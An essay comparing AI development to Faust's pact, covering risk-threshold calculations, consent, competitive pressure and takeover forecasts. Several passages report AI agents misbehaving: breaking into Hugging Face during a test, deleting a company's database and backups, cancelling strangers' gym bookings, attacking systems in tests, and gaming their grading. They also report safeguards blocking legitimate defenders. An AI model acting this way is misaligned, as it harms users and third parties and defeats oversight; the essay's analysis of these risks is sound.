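Weinberg believed in the technology he was building. Some AI developers are much more frightened of theirs, but they argue that it will arrive whether or not they take part. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". If he is right, a developer who refuses to build it only leaves the bargain to someone else. Anthropic reasons similarly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It considers the technology potentially very dangerous but describes its work on it as a calculated bet, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

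A leading AI company can study the most capable models, which matter most for safety. It can also show rivals that precautions are affordable. Amodei calls it "a no-brainer" for companies to take voluntary measures and encourage others to follow. He thinks governments will have to act too, but wants limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger.

Critics reply that careful builders speed up the race they fear. Much of their evidence predates Anthropic. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on the company that he wanted to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them. He reasoned that a lead would leave time to make the models safe. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and researchers at Meta pressed their managers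 to do the same. Amodei notes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training. Critics argue that by publishing these laws, they showed every competitor where to spend its money.

If so, the people who called powerful AI inevitable helped make it so. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project before ChatGPT showed it would pay. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who fears for his own life, writes in *Full speed ahead* that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on the race, and therefore on whether Häggström will live to 65. Häggström finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent".

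The builders have a better argument now than in 2020. Several companies are close to the front, and if any one left, the others would go on. The heads of rival companies endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and they would probably have listened less to someone with no models of his own. This is a reason for a careful company to stay in the race now, but it doesn't show that joining was right or justify going any faster than the company must to keep its influence. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's example has reduced the danger by more than its speed has increased it.

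### Working out the odds

A simple calculation can show how much risk a bargain is worth. Count refusing as zero. Accepting brings a gain *G* if all goes well and a loss *L* if there is a disaster, which has probability *p*. On average, accepting is better than refusing when

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > 0

Moving the terms in *p* to the other side gives *G* > *p*(*G* + *L*), so the rule is to accept when

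*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss would be nine times as large as the gain (*G* = 1, *L* = 9), the threshold is 10%, and any lower chance of disaster is acceptable. If the loss would be 99 times as large, the threshold falls to 1%.

As *L* grows without limit, the threshold shrinks to zero. Damnation is an infinite loss, so no finite gain can make up for even a tiny chance of it. Marlowe's Faustus calls hell a fable, but he would have to be certain of this to justify the bargain. If refusing also carries some risk of an infinite loss, though, both choices have an expected value of minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them.

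It also gives no answer when *p* is unknown. Suppose the threshold is 10% and all anyone can say is that the risk is between 1% and 50%. The bargain is good at one end of that range and terrible at the other. One response is to treat every possible value as equally likely. *Nuclear Power as a Public Issue*, an article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency, objects to this kind of move in the debate over nuclear power, calling it unreasonable to expect to get probabilities "from lack of knowledge".

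Two recent papers put numbers into calculations of this kind for AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) never mentions Faust, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says his figures for the annual risk are "completely made up". He values a year of life for the average American at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten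 times a year's consumption.

How long they should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, by which time they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should never start, because the first year's risk would amount to a 12% loss and the gain would be only 10%.

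In his second model, people face the danger only once, when they adopt the AI. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year. He then finds the largest risk of extinction worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
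| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

These are thresholds of the form *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *L* is the value of the future without AI and *G* is what a successful AI would add to it. When γ is above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a ceiling. If γ is just above 1, the ceiling is so high that infinite riches justify an enormous risk, but at 2 or 3 it is low enough that they justify only a small one. Longer lives justify a much bigger risk, because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them. For someone with a γ of 2, a 10% risk would be far too high if AI brought only faster growth, but acceptable if it also halved the death rate.

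The threshold also depends on how much weight people give the future. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and people care about the distant future as much as the present, the threshold falls to zero, just as it does for damnation. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the threshold, sometimes above 90%. Jones points out that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would disagree, and they should accept less risk than his figures allow.

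In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them about 1,400 by keeping their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately lengthens their expected lives if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%. In the terms of the rule, they stand to lose 40 years and gain 1,360. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same arithmetic would give a threshold of 33%.

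Bostrom then asks when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. In most of his cases, the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety work makes slow progress. He often favors building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. When the initial risk is unknown, he treats seven values between 1% and 99% as equally likely. Their average is 50%, far above most of Jones's thresholds but well below Bostrom's 97%.

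The 97% figure is easy to misuse. It marks the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, and few people make decisions on that basis alone. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately. The calculation also leaves out people who might be born later, and counting them could make the loss enormous. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper loosely as a reason to go faster. The reply was that caring only about existing people is one part of a fuller moral view and worth studying separately.

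No single threshold suits everyone. In Jones's first model, poor people have more reason to gamble than rich ones, and Bostrom expects the old and the sick to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent. In the same model, selfish people who care about their own survival should accept more risk, so a safer technique could tempt them to launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

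## Where the analogy fits AI and where it misleads

### Who signs and who pays

A threshold for acceptable risk leaves open who has the right to apply it. In the Faustbuch and in Marlowe, Faust has a fair claim to decide for himself because he stakes his own soul. AI developers stake other people's futures as well as their own, and most of those people haven't agreed to the risk and can't opt out.

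In *Are We All Faust?*, Indrimi, who directs the Centro Primo Levi, presses this point against Simon's view that all of us are caught in a Faustian pact. She asks who "us" is. Simon has in mind people who get mere convenience from technology and a corrupt few who get rich. Indrimi asks about the millions who have barely any of the conveniences yet, and who hope for clean water, an antibiotic or a tool that makes their work less likely to shorten their lives. These people made no pact, but they might lose what they had hoped for if a repentant Faust broke his, while he would lose only some comfort.

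Goethe's version includes people outside the bargain. Philemon and Baucis die after refusing to make way for Faust's land scheme, which he intends as a home for millions of people he hasn't consulted either. The bargain therefore harms some outsiders and could benefit others, but the deaths are immediate, while the millions exist only in Faust's plans.

Much of what powerful AI might do for the poor is also still only planned, and depends on who ends up owning the gains. Amodei imagines AI and chip companies earning about $3 trillion a year between them, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of America's yearly output, and Musk's had passed that share by January 2026. Amodei thinks democracy rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people, and he fears they would lose their leverage if AI could do their work. He recommends progressive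 taxation. He and Anthropic's other founders have also made a generous pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, though they would still choose who benefits.

Economists could eventually measure whether poor people gained from AI, but that wouldn't establish that a few companies had the right to take the risk for them. Establishing that would require some way of asking poor people, who might well say yes, since in Jones's first model they have more reason to gamble than rich people do. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, think ordinary people are able to answer, just as they can vote on where a nuclear plant goes without studying nuclear physics.

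### Whether anyone knows the price

Marlowe's Mephistopheles describes damnation from experience. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people who warn of one have to reason from how developers train AI and how it has behaved so far.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. In that case, Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition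 or soon after it. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world much more gradually, because organisations take time to adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had collected about 50 examples of officials or companies making decisions about individuals using software that predicts their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs use decades-old statistical methods and a few hand-picked variables.

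Slow adoption protects well against harm that comes through institutions, such as a court that trusts bad software. It protects less against systems still in the laboratory. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and no outside organisation had adopted them. But that break-in did minimal damage and fell far short of an irreversible takeover, and Christiano's forecast requires a great many defences to fail within three years.

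Other experts haven't settled the matter. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews a much more pessimistic book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and finds its case incomplete. Amodei concedes that AI may advance more slowly than he imagines and that some or all of the dangers he describes may never appear.

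Waiting won't fully settle whether Christiano is right that the risk is high. If November 2029 passes without a takeover, the risk could still have been high, and if a takeover happens, the evidence will come too late to be useful. Researchers can answer some narrower questions sooner, such as whether models optimise more for scores as training goes on and how quickly organisations let AI act unsupervised. Amodei adds that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be capable of finding that there isn't any.

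For now, the Faustbuch fits AI better than Marlowe's play does. Its Faust knows roughly what he has promised, doesn't take it seriously, and asks for the details after signing.

### Mephistopheles, Homunculus or a genie

A pact needs a second party who wants something. Mephistopheles wants Faust's soul, and he keeps most of his promises in order to get it. AI developers, by contrast, are building the party they are supposed to be bargaining with, and it has made no demands.

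Homunculus, a character in Goethe's *Faust Part II*, is a closer analogue to AI. Faust's former assistant Wagner makes him, a tiny man in a glass flask, while Mephistopheles stands by. Homunculus is immediately cleverer than his maker. He can see what the unconscious Faust is dreaming and knows where to take him to recover. He leaves for Greece with Faust and Mephistopheles and tells Wagner to stay at home with his parchments. Mephistopheles remarks that in the end we depend on the creatures we have made. Homunculus can't live outside the flask and longs for a body, and he finally smashes the glass against a sea nymph's chariot and spills into the waves.

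Homunculus represents AI's origins better than Mephistopheles does. Wagner makes him without striking a deal, doesn't understand him and can't keep him. But Homunculus tempts nobody and risks only his own life. If AI resembles him, the tempter must be something else, such as the money and power that AI seems to offer.

Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Schneier, a security expert, prefer the analogy of a genie, which grants a wish exactly as worded and leaves the wisher sorry. They begin with three incidents from 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. In April, an agent hit a snag during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent, which made the news in August, got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Each agent completed its task in a way the person in charge had not intended.

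King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, had the same trouble. The gods granted his wish faithfully, but he couldn't list in advance all the exceptions he needed, including his food and his daughter. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026) applies the myth to an advanced AI that causes disaster by pursuing a poorly thought-out prompt. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave a similar warning in 1964, quoted in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020). He expected learning machines to be as literal-minded as magic. A machine told to win a war game might exterminate its own side unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory.

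Midas loses his daughter because he words his wish carelessly, whereas Faust agrees to give up his soul. Better wording would have saved Midas, and a stronger pentagram would have saved Musk's demon-summoning magician, but the contract in Marlowe's *Doctor Faustus* works as written. Clearer instructions and closer supervision can likewise reduce AI accidents, but if the harm is one of the deal's terms, people have to refuse the deal or change those terms.

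Faust also makes some of Midas's mistakes. In the Faustbuch he forgets to repeat his demand for truthful answers when he draws up the second list, and in Goethe he wants the old couple moved, but they die. A wish can also go wrong even when it is worded well. Gorham's *Breaking the Spell of AI's Fairy Tale Wish* quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought in 1958 that the modern age had taught people to glorify labour just as machines were about to free them from it, so they would get their wish after losing the ability to enjoy it.

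The old wish stories allow only one attempt. In *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, Liming Zhu thinks AI gives people more chances, because they can make an agent explain its plan, have a person or another AI inspect it, and stop the agent. People would struggle to foresee that an agent will cancel a stranger's gym booking, but they can easily see the problem once the plan mentions it. Zhu doesn't think adding rules is enough, since an agent also has to recognise when a rule applies. In tests at Anthropic, models attacked real systems after being told everything was a simulation, and one carried on even after noticing signs that it might be on the open internet. Rules can also be too strict. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to investigate the attack on it, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from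 attackers.

*The Flaw in the Paperclip Maximizer Thought Experiment*, a LessWrong post, is much more pessimistic. It argues that the image of a literal-minded genie misleads people into believing a better-worded wish would be safe. According to the post, nobody knows how to ask a superintelligent AI for ten paperclips without causing a massacre, "no matter how precise our wording", because developers can't reliably give such a system any particular goal. Many of today's agents complete tasks without hurting anyone, but they aren't superintelligent, so they don't settle the question.

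Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, propose measuring how far an agent's actions stray from what the user meant. If you ask a friend for coffee, you don't have to tell them not to snatch it from a stranger. Researchers could test whether giving agents fuller instructions closes this gap. If it does, the genie is a good comparison. If agents that clearly understand the request still chase a high score, as Christiano fears, training will have given them aims that nobody chose. They would then resemble Mephistopheles in one important way, since he too serves his master while pursuing aims of his own.

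### Desire and pressure

Faust has no rivals. In Marlowe's play, the other magicians he knows, Valdes and Cornelius, are happy to teach him, and nobody is trying to make a deal with the devil before he does. He signs because he wants what Mephistopheles can give him.

AI developers say they have much less choice than Faust had. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would build it "nearly as fast", and that authoritarian states would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. He called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he called for a slowdown himself, and the heads of rival companies endorsed it.

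He had not reversed himself completely. Even in January he favoured a modest delay, which democracies would make possible by denying authoritarian countries advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and in September he still tied any slowdown to the size of the democracies' lead. But the speed of the endorsements suggests that some of the pressure came from what each developer expected the others to do, and those expectations can change, as they can in the assurance game.

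Many people in the AI race could be both trapped by competition and tempted by what they could gain, because the rivals are competing for something they all want. Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain, and he puts the money at stake at trillions of dollars a year.

One way to tell the motives apart is to watch how a company responds to rules that would also bind its competitors. A developer that races only because it has to should welcome them. Axios reported in September that Pachocki thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that Pachocki's company, OpenAI, had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet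 require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A company can have honest objections to a particular bill, so opposing these proposals is only modest evidence of desire. A long record of opposing every binding rule would be much stronger evidence.

Raghavan and Schneier distrust any technology sold as inevitable. Salesmen made the same claim for the tractor, the sewing machine and the industrial robot, and in each case laws, unions, courts and public opinion eventually shaped how people used it, though usually after much preventable damage. Whether they could shape AI in the same way depends on whether people could recover from the damage, which is the question Christiano and his critics debate.

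### What the story takes for granted

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the Faust story is too comforting. He told Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, that *Faust*, *Frankenstein* and *The Matrix* all carry the reassuring message that nothing better than a human being is possible. In these stories, someone tries to create a utopia with technology, but something goes wrong and the result is a dystopia. Harari finds Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* far more frightening because the attempt succeeds.

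In *You Are Equal To The Spirit You Understand*, Gardels cites a scene from Goethe's *Faust*. Before Faust meets Mephistopheles, he conjures up the Earth Spirit, which weaves the living world, and claims to be its peer. The Spirit mocks him: "You are equal to the spirit you understand. Not me!" Gardels takes this as a warning to people who know a lot about a little. His example is Craig Venter, a pioneer of genome mapping, who once spoke of having control over biological design but by 2023 was saying that biologists still understood less than 1% of how human genes function. Harari replies that people are about to create inorganic life, which natural selection never produced, and might then face the Spirit as equals.

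The Earth Spirit only partly answers Harari, because people can build things they don't understand. AI developers regularly do, and one of OpenAI's models has already solved a mathematical problem that no one else could. But Harari isn't quite fair to Goethe. Goethe's Homunculus surpasses his maker without bringing disaster on anyone, and his Faust ends up in heaven. Harari's complaint fits *Frankenstein* better than any of the three Faust stories, since Faust's trouble comes from a devil who was always more powerful than he was.

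Amodei distrusts the religious tone of much talk about AI, and is as wary of prophecies of salvation as he is of prophecies of doom. He uses "doomerism" to mean both believing that doom is certain and thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way. He thinks some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they used the language of religion and science fiction to demand extreme action without the evidence to justify it. A backlash followed, and by 2026 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks, although he thought the real danger had come much closer.

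This objection obviously applies to comparing AI to a pact with the devil, but Amodei sometimes uses such language himself. He describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage and writes that humanity's survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul". The title of his earlier essay on AI's benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*, echoes a Richard Brautigan poem that Musa Giuliano quotes to illustrate the utopia many technologists hope for.

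Musa Giuliano shows that AI researchers have talked this way from the start. Allen Newell, who helped create two of the earliest AI programs, called computing "the technology of enchantment" and meant it literally. A drawback of this habit is that vivid stories draw attention to a few possible futures and away from others. Each added detail also makes a scenario feel more plausible, even though it makes the scenario less probable.

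Storytellers also change legends to suit their own time. Golems are clay figures brought to life with sacred words, and people now often cite them as a warning about machines that escape control. One scholar cited by Musa Giuliano says that golems in the earliest stories neither served nor threatened their makers. Writers added both traits later, as attitudes to science changed. The ending of the Faust legend changed similarly, from damnation to salvation, over about two and a half centuries, and neither ending is evidence of how AI will turn out. But Musa Giuliano thinks it would be a serious mistake to dismiss the dangers of AI because people describe them in mythical terms.

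Ball, a science writer, is less forgiving and accuses the AI industry of imposing its story of doom on everyone else, with help from a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. The story flatters the people who tell it, because it implies that only a genius could make something so dangerous. Ball would therefore challenge the framing rather than the probabilities of doom. Faust, a scholar who has outgrown every human teacher, fits this self-portrait well. But a warning can be correct even if it flatters the person who gives it, and Ball's argument gives no reason to think that the next agents to escape a test will do as little damage as OpenAI's did.
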